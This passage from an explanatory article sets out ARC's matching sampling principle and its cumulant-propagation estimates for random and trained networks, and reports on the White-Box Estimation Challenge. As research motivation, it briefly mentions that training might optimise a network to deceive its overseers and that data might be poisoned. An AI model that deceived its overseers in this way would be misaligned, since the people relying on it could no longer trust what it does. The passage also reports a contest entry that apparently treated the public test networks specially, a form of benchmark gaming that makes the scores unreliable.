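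ARC applies the rule only to the network. It is willing to learn facts about the world from samples, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, because no analysis of the weights can reveal them. It argues that gradient descent has heavily optimised the weights to look good to us, and possibly to deceive us, whereas nothing has optimised the data in that way, unless someone has poisoned it.

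Hilton says that few edge cases remain and that ARC can classify most algorithms with confidence, but he accepts that other people can't yet apply and check the definition. For now, nobody outside ARC can prove or refute the principle in general, because ARC would have to decide whether the estimator counts. The problem is smaller for particular algorithms, since one that never runs the network on an input clearly isn't sampling.

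### A circuit that uses ten of its inputs

The Alignment Research Center uses the example of a circuit with 100 input bits and one output bit to explain why it expects mechanistic estimates to keep up with sampling. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 samples, which give an estimate with a typical error of 0.005.

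If the circuit behaved like a random function of all its inputs, its average would differ from 0.5 by around 2⁻⁵¹. A gap of 0.01 is more than 20 trillion times larger, so by the no-coincidence principle it must have a reason. One possible reason is that different gates use the same inputs, as in the circuit with the shared x₂. The advice can describe this overlap, so G can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

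The output might instead depend only on the first ten input bits. There are then 1,024 distinct cases, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 502 of them. In 1,024 coin flips, 502 heads is an ordinary result, within one standard deviation of the expected 512. The advice only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. G can then run the 1,024 cases and get the exact average.

Suppose that G has time for only 512 runs. It should check half the cases and count the others as 1/2 each. If 251 of the checked cases output 1, the estimate is (251 + 256)/1,024 ≈ 0.495, about halfway between the default and the truth. For circuits of this kind, with 1,024 outputs that look like coin flips, the typical errors are as follows:

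| Runs | Typical error of sampling | Typical error of the mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.015 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0 |

The mechanistic estimate does well with few runs because 0.5 is already a good guess, and with many runs because it can cover every case. Its advantage is smallest at 512 runs, where its typical error is half that of sampling and its squared error is a quarter of sampling's.

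ARC claims only to match sampling because no estimator can beat sampling by more than a constant factor on every network and at every budget, and the principle ignores constant factors. For any budget of m runs, some circuits depend on 2m effectively random cases. An estimator with that budget has to guess at least half of them, so its expected squared error is at least 1/(16m), compared with 1/(4m) for sampling.

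ARC nevertheless hopes to beat sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure that G could use. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano makes the bolder conjecture that, for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra compute than the best empirical method does. The circuit is consistent with this, since the mechanistic error falls to zero after 1,024 runs and the sampling error never does. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* extends the principle from sampling to every estimation procedure, provided the mechanistic estimator has access to the process that selected the weights, such as a training run.

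### The premises

The general argument rests on five premises, which are not equally secure.

1. If an estimate is wrong by more than the leftover randomness allows, it has missed some structure. This is the no-coincidence principle applied to errors.
2. A description about as long as θ can capture all the structure that matters. G already has the weights, which determine the average for every context, so the advice can't add information in the strict sense. It saves computation by recording facts that would take too long to work out. The premise is that so few facts are enough for nearly all contexts.
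3. One estimator can make use of any such description. This is the boldest premise, because someone has to write G before seeing the weights, so it must be ready for kinds of structure that nobody has thought of.
4. Once G knows the structure, checking individual cases handles the rest at least as well as sampling does. The circuit shows how.
5. An explainer can find the description during training. The "train and explain" version needs this, and ARC's main version does not.

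ARC supports the general idea by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that if you know a deterministic method is so bad that random choices would be better, you should be able to use that knowledge to design a better deterministic one. The remark assumes that you know why the method is bad. With sampling, you need to know only that the inputs are representative, and you can correct a bad estimate without knowing what caused the error.

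Even if all the premises hold, the guarantee covers only the average error across contexts. Suppose outputs are 0 or 1, each about half the time, and G has time for 10,000 runs. Sampling has an average squared error of 0.000025. G could match this with an error of 1 on one context in 40,000 and exact estimates on all the others. Someone who picks the contexts could then always pick ones where G is wrong.

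Mean squared error is also a lenient measure for rare events. If an event has probability 10⁻⁹, an estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling with a million runs has an expected squared error of 10⁻¹⁵, because on the rare occasions when the event occurs once, the estimate jumps to 10⁻⁶. Returning 0 therefore beats sampling by a factor of a thousand, though it gives no information about the event. Matching sampling at a given budget is informative only for events that have a fair chance of appearing in the samples.

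### One estimator for every program

The principle is most ambitious when M is a universal Turing machine, which reads a program and runs it. The weights θ are then the text of a program, and M_θ(c, x) is its output on c and x. The Alignment Research Center stops every program after a million steps to avoid questions about running time. If the principle holds in this case, a single estimator can predict the average output of any such program, given advice that explains the program's structure.

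Solving this case would solve the others, because any network M_θ is equivalent to a program made up of the weights and a fixed set of instructions for using them. The universal estimator can therefore handle M_θ with only slightly longer advice.

The principle also has a version without advice, in which θ is empty and the random context c is the program. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so an estimator could do well on average without capturing much structure. ARC calls the claim bold because G must converge to the right answer on every program as ε shrinks, including the rare ones with sophisticated structure.

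The convergence can be extremely slow, though. A single k-bit program makes up 2⁻ᵏ of the average, so its squared error can be 2ᵏ times the allowed average. For 100-bit programs, the guarantee barely limits the error on any one program until 1/ε² is around 2¹⁰⁰. With that much time, G could try roughly every 100-bit explanation. This fits ARC's guess that such an estimator would involve a systematic search for structure.

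### Compression as advice

ARC's leading idea for finding a general estimator is to use compression. It calls a program θ efficiently compressible if there is a much shorter program that writes out θ, in time proportional to θ's length, and then runs it. The approach has two steps:

1. Find an estimator that needs no advice and is accurate on every program that isn't efficiently compressible.
2. For any other program, let the advice π be an efficient compression of it. G checks that π really does produce θ, then applies the estimator from step 1 to π instead of θ. If π is itself efficiently compressible, use a shorter one.

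The hope behind step 1 is that an estimator that works for random programs also works for all incompressible ones. Intuitively, any structure that could mislead an estimator would also let us write the program more briefly.

Hilton's circuit that always outputs TRUE is a small example. Specifying each of its 15 gates and 30 wires takes 45 bits. Since the bottom half copies the top half with everything negated, 22 bits and a rule for copying are enough. This shorter description makes the relation between the halves explicit, but the estimator still has to work out that either a statement or its negation must be true.

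The approach is difficult because the compression must be efficient. A rare program can be described briefly by its place in a list of rare programs, but that description may take exponential time to unpack. ARC reports that when mechanistic estimators fail, there tends to be a short description that is also fast to unpack, though it has not proved this.

A short description can also be correct but too slow to use. ARC's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games only by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. A short program could therefore generate the weights, but it would have to repeat the whole training run. ARC suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

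The same idea can turn a worst case into an average one. A circuit that ignores 90 of its 100 inputs is very unusual among all circuits, but it may be typical of circuits that ignore those 90. If the advice specifies this smaller family, G can apply a method that works for random members of it. The length of the shortest description of a family in which a circuit is typical is called the circuit's sophistication.

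Finding the compression is a separate problem. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If someone used one to generate a network's weights from a short secret, the secret would give an efficient compression, but nobody could recover it from the weights alone. ARC makes a similar point about obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC concludes that an explainer needs access to the training process, where it could copy the secret.

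Gradient descent uses no secret that an explainer could copy. The structure in a trained network builds up over many small updates, and replaying them all takes too long to count as an efficient compression. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it is unclear whether an explainer would have time to find the compression whenever the training process has time to find weights with special structure. ARC also says that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which the estimator has to use structure, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

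### Compared with surprise accounting

Surprise accounting and the matching sampling principle set different requirements for the same explanation. In the circuit with ten relevant inputs, surprise accounting leaves almost nothing to explain once we know that the other 90 don't matter, because 502 ones is an unremarkable count, like the hash function's 131 TRUEs out of 256. But the matching sampling principle also requires the estimator to find that the average is 0.49, because sampling would reveal it.

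In its 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC replaces the single estimator G with a family G_m, where m is the amount of compute available. The advice covers the structure, and the estimator works out the endless unstructured details, such as the 502 ones, as m grows. Surprise accounting has no agreed way to count the estimator's computation, whereas here the sampler determines how much the estimator can use.

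The newer measure also avoids choices that surprise accounting leaves open, because it needs neither a reference class of alternative networks nor a count of the bits of optimization that training supplied. It needs only a plot of error against compute for the estimator and for sampling. Some choices remain. In an early comparison, Hilton counted one term of a polynomial as equal to one sample, although a term takes more work. He noted that this made the relative height of the two lines on his plot somewhat arbitrary, so he relied on the mechanistic line being slightly steeper.

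ARC calls the new goal more concrete and more directly useful, but doesn't claim that it is easier. In a reply under the essay, ARC wrote that the recent changes make the agenda look "a lot more ambitious", since the advice now has to account for all of a model's learned structure. Getting started has become easier, because random networks need no advice and the comparison with sampling is clear. But success on random networks doesn't test the premises about explanations.

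## Estimating random networks without running them

Random networks are the simplest test of the matching sampling principle, because they need no advice. ARC's method starts from the distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to work out how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. The exact distribution of a layer's activations is too complicated to write down, so the method passes only summary statistics from one layer to the next.

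### Means and covariances

Consider a network with a single input x, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its two hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and its output is ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Since h₁ − h₂ = x, the output is just ReLU(x), which averages 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. An estimator that presumes the hidden neurons are independent gets a different answer:

1. The mean of h₁ is 0.399 and its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The same is true of h₂.
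2. If h₁ and h₂ are independent, their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682.
3. If the difference is also normal, its ReLU averages √0.682 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329.

This estimate is 17% too low because step 2 is wrong. The two neurons are never both positive, so the average of h₁h₂ is 0 and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² ≈ −0.159. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.159 = 1, and the estimate becomes 0.399, the true value.

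The first calculation uses mean propagation, and the corrected one uses covariance propagation. Linear layers are easy for both. If a layer's activations have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, then multiplying them by a weight matrix W gives means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ, whatever the distribution. The ReLU is harder, so the method approximates its inputs as normal. This is reasonable in a wide random network, because each input is a weighted sum of many activations.

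### Expanding the ReLU

We found the covariance of h₁ and h₂ by noticing that they are never both positive. The general method uses Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. When z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, no two of them are correlated, and we can write the ReLU as a weighted sum of them:

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

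Now take two such variables, z and z′, with correlation ρ. The average product of their degree-k polynomials is k!ρᵏ, and polynomials of different degrees have an average product of 0. Multiplying the two expansions together therefore gives

Cov(ReLU(z), ReLU(z′)) = ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

In the example, z is x and z′ is −x, so ρ = −1 and the series is −0.25 + 0.080 + 0.007 + …, which converges to −0.159. The first term alone gives an output estimate of 0.434, and the first two give 0.403.

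ARC's covariance propagation keeps only the first term for two different neurons. This would be a poor approximation in the two-neuron example, but in a wide random network the correlation between two neurons is typically around 1/√n, where n is the width. At width 256 that is 1/16, so the first term is about 0.016 and the second about 0.0003. A neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, and using only the first term would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. ARC therefore computes variances exactly.

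### Cumulants

Means and covariances don't capture how lopsided a distribution is. Suppose the example network's output is instead ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which equals ReLU(|x| − 1). Its true average is 0.167. The sum h₁ + h₂ = |x| has mean 0.798 and variance 0.363, and treating it as normal gives an estimate of 0.153, which is too low because the normal approximation misses the long right tail of |x|.

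Cumulants measure such departures from a normal distribution. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, the second is its variance, and the third is the average of its cubed deviation from the mean. Groups of variables have joint cumulants, written κ, and the joint cumulant of two variables is their covariance. The general definition is that the average of a product equals a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, where each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For three variables,

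E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

For normal variables, every cumulant of order three or higher is zero. A joint cumulant is also zero if some of its variables are independent of the rest, so setting an unknown cumulant to zero is a form of the presumption of independence.

The third cumulant of |x| is 0.218. To include it, we expand the ReLU in Hermite polynomials around the mean and variance of its input, multiply the third coefficient, 0.348, by the cumulant and divide by 3! = 6. This raises the estimate by 0.013 to 0.165, much closer to the true value of 0.167.

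Cumulant propagation does this for a whole network. We choose a highest order K, pass all cumulants up to order K through each layer and treat the rest as zero. Linear layers are still exact. A third-order cumulant of the new values, for example, is the sum of

W_ai W_bj W_ck κ(X_i, X_j, X_k)

over all i, j and k.

Higher-order cumulants can be dropped safely in a wide random network because they are small. A cumulant of r different neurons typically has size around n^(−(r−1)/2), so ignoring order K + 1 causes a squared error of around 1/nᴷ. Cumulants with repeated neurons, such as variances, can be larger. When K is odd, ARC therefore tracks one extra number that sums up the most important repeated terms of order K + 1. For K = 1, this number is the total variance.

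Without these two adjustments, for powers of a single neuron and for the extra sum, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

### Faster than sampling

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* analyses this method for MLPs with n inputs, n outputs and n neurons in each hidden layer. The weights are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps the size of the signal steady from layer to layer. The inputs are also normal.

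ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that, for MLPs of width n and fixed depth, its method achieves a typical error of ε in time proportional to n/ε², provided ε² is at most around 1/n². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², since it needs 1/ε² runs and each run multiplies by n × n matrices.

The method saves time because its error falls quickly as K increases. The highest-order cumulants have a compact form that reduces the running time to around nᴷ when K is at least 3. With K = 3, the squared error is around 1/n³ after around n³ operations. Sampling would need n³ runs, or n⁵ operations, to match it. That is n² times as many operations, but the advantage narrows to n for errors that fall between one K and the next, so the theorem guarantees a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and ARC believes that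 it extends to others such as ReLU.

For a network of width 256 with four hidden layers, ARC's formulas give these approximate operation counts:

| Highest order K | Squared error shrinks like | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | 1.1 million |
| 2 | 1/n² | 480 million |
| 3 | 1/n³ | 11 billion |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | 2.1 trillion |

The cheapest version costs about as much as running the network twice.

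ARC tested the method on ReLU networks and measured the true averages with about 17 billion samples each. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at compute budgets across seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample points more evenly than random sampling does, improved on plain sampling at most about tenfold. Results for the activation functions GELU and tanh were similar.

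### Rare events and training

To test rare events, ARC replaced the final ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. It compared third-order cumulant propagation with sampling about 5,700 inputs, which takes a similar number of operations. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative ARC tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,700.

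The third cumulant matters much more here than it does for averages. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. If the variable has a third cumulant of 0.1, the same kind of correction raises this probability to about 0.0019, an increase of 44%, but doesn't change the average of its ReLU. In ARC's tests, estimating the mean, variance and third cumulant from samples did better than estimating only the mean and variance and assuming a normal distribution. Computing the third cumulant from the weights did better still.

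Because the estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, gradient descent can also train a network on it directly. ARC trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16. It treated the two as one larger network that receives the same input twice, and used covariance propagation to estimate the average squared difference between their outputs A and B:

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

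This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar number of operations per step. One possible reason is that sampling errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, while the errors of cumulant propagation are systematic and may not cancel. Another is that the student stops being a random network once training begins.

### Where the method falls short

The operation counts overstate the method's practical advantage because they assume efficient code for symmetric tables of cumulants, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't written. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often does worse than sampling when compared by running time, although it still does better with two hidden layers. ARC expects better code to close most of this gap.

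Depth is a more serious problem. ARC conjectures that with L hidden layers, the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, and its tests roughly match this. Going from 4 layers to 32 would then multiply the third-order method's squared error by 512, while the error of sampling stays the same relative to the variance of the output. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order method did worse than sampling. Narrow networks are difficult for the same reason, and raising K can increase the error on them.

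The method also relies on the weights being random. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can be large, and an estimator would need a way to identify which ones to track.

### Random products

Cumulant propagation belongs to a family that ARC calls deduction–projection estimators. A deduction step carries the calculation forward exactly, and a projection step simplifies the result before it becomes unmanageable. In cumulant propagation, the projection step drops the higher cumulants.

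ARC has applied the same approach to three problems, each of which asks for the average, over a random x, of a product of k random factors:

- **Half-spaces.** x is a random point in n dimensions, and each factor is 1 if x lies on the positive side of a random plane through the origin and 0 otherwise. The average is the chance that x lies on the positive side of all k planes, which is also the chance that all k neurons of a one-layer ReLU network are active.
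- **#3-SAT.** x sets n variables to true or false, and each factor is 1 if x satisfies a random condition such as "x₁ or x₅ or not x₈". The average is the fraction of settings that satisfy all k conditions.
- **Permanents.** x picks one entry from every row and column of a random table of 0s and 1s, and each factor is the entry from one row.

The presumption of independence gives default estimates of 2⁻ᵏ for the half-spaces and (7/8)ᵏ for #3-SAT. To improve on them, the estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and keeps a simplified description of g, the product so far. The answer is the average of g times f, where f is the product of the remaining factors, so the estimator should keep the parts of g that are likely to correlate with f and drop the rest.

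ARC knows the distribution of f, which is enough to identify those parts. For half-spaces with m planes remaining, the average of f(x)f(y) over random planes is

((1 − θ/π)/2)ᵐ,

where θ is the angle between x and y. Linear algebra then ranks the possible features of g by how strongly a random f tends to correlate with them. The strongest feature left out determines the worst possible error.

Up to logarithmic factors, the resulting estimators roughly match or beat sampling for half-spaces and #3-SAT, but they do worse than sampling for permanents. The approach requires a problem with enough symmetry that someone can work out the ranking by hand. ARC has published these results as working notes.

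### A public contest

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to find better estimation methods. The contest allows any method, but ARC writes in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network without biases and estimates the average activation of every neuron for normally distributed inputs. Only the last layer counts towards the ranking. In Phase 1, the score for each network was

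squared error × max(0.1, share of the compute budget used),

and lower is better. (AIcrowd had originally set the minimum multiplier at 0.5.) A plain sampler gains nothing by using fewer samples, because halving them doubles the error and halves the multiplier. Prizes depend on a final run on networks that the contestants haven't seen.

The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) reports that Phase 1 kept the width, raised the depth to 32 layers and quadrupled the budget to 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, enough to run each network about 65,000 times. ARC's conjecture implies that a deeper network of the same width is harder for cumulant propagation, and this was true in Phase 1. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be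 based on variations of sampling".

Phase 1 had no final results as of early October 2026. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the entries, and one participant expected the winners to be announced on 15 November. The warm-up scores don't count towards the final ranking. Information about the methods comes from AIcrowd's remark and from contestants who published their work, who may not include the winners. One contestant found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had scored better than his own, and nearly all of those 864 were undocumented.

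The public scores also need to be read with care. *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (marius_binner, 2026) points to an entry that used a varying number of operations on the public test networks but exactly the same number on every private one, which suggests that it treated the public ones specially. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that no published method could explain the scores of two entries that the organisers removed from the top of the public board. A contestant wrote the census with help from a language model, but it traces its claims to the individual write-ups.

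### What the leading entries did

Most of the best published entries replaced random inputs with carefully chosen ones. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every activation, so the average activation over normal inputs is the average input length, about 15.98 in 256 dimensions, times the average activation over all directions. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) describes a set of 66,048 directions for estimating the average over directions. The set consists of 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions, together with their opposites. Any two directions from different groups have an inner product of exactly 1/16 or −1/16.

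Averaging over these directions is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 5. In skibidi toilet's measurements, the part of the output that such polynomials capture accounts for about 36% of its variance, and the other 64% still causes error. The entry also uses the weights. It corrects the first two layers with exact formulas, and a pilot run identifies neurons that rarely activate, so the main run can skip them. By ARC's definition the method is still sampling, because it assumes that the network behaves in other directions much as it does in the chosen ones. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a similar set of directions and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

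Some entries mixed sampling with deduction. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes one that samples through the first 31 layers and uses formulas for the last. In the census, an entry of this design scored only modestly better than plain sampling. The contestant Team Puffi did better by using deduction to correct the sampling error. Its entry propagates cumulants through the first nine layers, where they are still fairly accurate, and compares the result with the averages from the chosen directions. It then estimates the effect of the discrepancy on the last layer and subtracts part of that estimate. This reduced the squared error by 17.6% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

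| Approach | Public score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| Sampling for 31 layers, formulas for the last | 5.0 |
| Chosen directions (skye_nygaard) | 1.55 |
| Chosen directions, skipping inactive neurons (kaileh57) | 0.97 |
| Chosen directions, corrected with cumulants (Team Puffi) | 0.91 |
| Cumulants only (Team Puffi) | 16.5 |

The difference between 0.97 and 0.91 is too small to mean much, since the entry by skibidi toilet scored 0.86 on the public networks and 1.07 on 100 new ones. The difference between cumulants alone and everything else is much larger.

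### Why deduction lost at 32 layers

At the Phase 1 size, skibidi toilet found that ARC's cumulant method had a squared error of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ with little compute, and 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ with three times the full budget. The chosen directions had a squared error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ with 41% of the budget. An earlier edition of the census, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the gain from third-order propagation falls from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. Fourth-order propagation ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

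The main cause is error in the means. One contestant found that later layers neither shrink nor magnify this error, so it accumulates over all 32 layers. Another replaced the propagated values with the true means and covariances at every layer, and this hypothetical estimator scored 0.55 × 10⁻⁷, better than any of the published entries above. Means and covariances would therefore be enough to compete if someone could compute them accurately with little compute, but nobody has found a way to do that.

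Contestants improved on ARC's method. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) calibrated the propagation on other random networks and improved on its starting point by a factor of about eight. Team Puffi's cumulant estimator keeps a heavily compressed version of the fourth-order terms. Its squared error at layer 32 was 48% lower than that of the full fourth-order method, with about 1/200 of the compute, but its error was still about eight times that of the chosen directions.

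Team Puffi also measured how fast the error grows with depth L. For ARC's third- and fourth-order methods, it grows roughly as L to the power 2.69 and 4.13, close to the 3 and 4 that ARC conjectured. For Team Puffi's own estimator, the exponent is 2.21. These growth rates matter more for the matching sampling principle than the scores do, because the principle allows for constant factors. Doing worse than sampling at a single size can't refute it, but an estimator whose error keeps growing with depth will eventually be worse than sampling by more than any constant factor. A mechanistic estimator that satisfies the principle for deep random networks would need an exponent of zero, and nobody has published such an estimator.

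The contest doesn't show that such an estimator is impossible. Phase 1 lasted only about two months, and ARC had already listed deep random networks as an open problem. The gap is larger for ARC's broader conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match every other method, since the best published entry that uses sampling scored about 18 times better than the best that relies on cumulants alone. However, sampling with chosen directions may have little room left to improve. The census describes a proof by kaileh57 that, in the limit of wide networks, no fixed set of that many directions with non-negative weights can do more than 0.03% better. Further progress would have to come from arithmetic that takes less computation or from the weights.

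Phase 2 uses networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers, which AIcrowd chose to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. By ARC's conjectured formula, the third-order error should be 512 times smaller than at the Phase 1 size. But ARC's version would need about 9 × 10¹² operations, four times the new limit, so contestants would have to find one that uses fewer. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

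## Explaining trained networks

ARC's estimates for random networks work because the weights are independent. Training changes all the weights together to reduce a single loss, so an estimator for a trained network needs advice about the resulting structure. ARC has looked for this structure in tiny networks that people can analyze by hand, and in a larger but simple kind of network in which training changes only one layer.

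### Finding the second-largest number

AlgZoo, the collection of tiny trained networks that ARC published in January 2026, contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights. There are four families, one for each task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that includes the ten-parameter network from the discussion of surprise accounting. A network in this family reads n numbers, one at a time, and has to give the position of the second-largest. Each time it reads a number x, its d hidden neurons change from h to

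ReLU(Ah + bx),

where A is a d × d matrix and b is a list of d weights. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into one score per position, and the highest score is the answer. ARC has analysed three of these networks and built a better version of each by hand:

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of the handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
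| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

Language models can easily do these tasks. ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand networks like these, and that interpretability researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models.

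The network with 32 weights is too deep for ARC to accept a piece-by-piece check, like the one for the ten-parameter network, as an explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the work. A symmetry is a change to the input that has a predictable effect on the output. In the handmade ten-parameter network, for example, changing the sign of both inputs swaps the two hidden neurons, which swaps the two scores, so once we know what the network does when x₀ is positive, we also know what it does when x₀ is negative. A trained network has such symmetries only approximately, so using them introduces some error, though it saves computation.

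ARC produced two estimates of the 32-weight network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of compute. Both roughly match the accuracy found by sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network.

### Inside the network with 432 weights

The largest of the three networks has too many linear pieces to check, even with symmetries. ARC looked instead for features, meaning quantities that the hidden neurons keep track of. Neurons 2 and 4 take almost no input from the other neurons, and to a good approximation their weights make them compute

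new h₂ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄), new h₄ = ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄).

Together they store the running maximum, which is the largest number so far (or 0 if every number has been negative). Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Neurons 6 and 7 use these two values:

new h₆ = ReLU(h₂ − x), new h₇ = ReLU(h₂ + h₄ − x).

Neuron 7 therefore holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same quantity, except that its maximum leaves out the number before the latest one. Here is what happens when the network reads 0.5, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.9:

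| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After the third number, 1.2, neurons 6 and 7 differ by 0.7 because leaving out 1.2 lowers the maximum by that amount. So 1.2 is the largest number so far, and the second-largest is 0.5. After the fourth number, −0.3, the two neurons have the same value because leaving out −0.3 doesn't change the maximum. Neuron 1 combines the other four neurons to get the maximum without the number two places before the latest. ARC calls a maximum that omits one number a leave-one-out maximum.

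ARC extended the pattern into a handmade network with 22 hidden neurons, which computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and gives the right answer 99% of the time. The maxima never go below 0, so they can't represent a negative second-largest number. The second-largest of ten normally distributed numbers is negative in about 1.1% of sequences (11 in 1,024), and these sequences may account for most of the network's errors.

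This analysis shows that leave-one-out maxima are a good way to do the task, but it doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has identified the roles of only five of the sixteen neurons. Most of the other eleven have many strong connections, and most of the trained neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade network.

The weights are also only close to the round numbers in the formulas, and ARC hasn't accounted for the difference. Suppose the weights that preserve the running maximum were 0.98 instead of 1. A maximum that came first in the sequence would then shrink by 17% while the network read the other nine numbers, and a smaller number could overtake it. Estimating the accuracy requires working out how often errors like this change the answer.

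### ARC's open challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same compute. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications. Sampling a thousand runs gives a typical error of 0.7 percentage points, so a competing method has to be about as accurate with roughly three million multiplications. ARC would consider a solution a major breakthrough. It expects that one would have to combine features with the kind of case-checking it used on the smaller networks, and that most of the analysis would have to be automated.

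A method that always returned 95.3% would be exactly right for this one network. To catch such methods, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the method's squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds would be a better test but would take more compute, and AlgZoo includes five more networks of the same shape for this purpose.

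Readers of ARC's post have made some progress. One found that the network is always right if every number except the largest two is set to zero, so its errors must come from interference by the other eight numbers. The same reader found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads, and that the output weights convert the angle into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, records whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

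The reader got these results mostly by running the network and looking at its activations. Someone asked whether the argument could become a mechanistic estimate, adding that it would have to deduce the correlations from the weights. The reader replied with code that treats the network as linear once we know which neurons are active, but gave no estimate of the accuracy.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have solved the challenge by computing an accuracy of 0.953019 directly from the weights. The evidence is a summary written by a language model, and the code is private. According to the summary, the result agrees with sampling to all six decimal places. An estimate from a million independent samples would typically be off by 0.0002, so agreement this close suggests that the method classified the errors in a sample instead of predicting them. In the same discussion, Christiano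 wrote that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

### Training only the last layer

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center described its first serious work on larger trained networks. The network is an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The first-layer weights w₁, …, w_N keep their random initial values, and training changes only the second-layer weights v₁, …, v_N. The network computes

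f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x),

and then applies the activation function σ once more to get the output. The estimator has to match sampling for every possible v, on average over the random first layer. In the terms of the matching sampling principle, v is θ and the first layer is the context.

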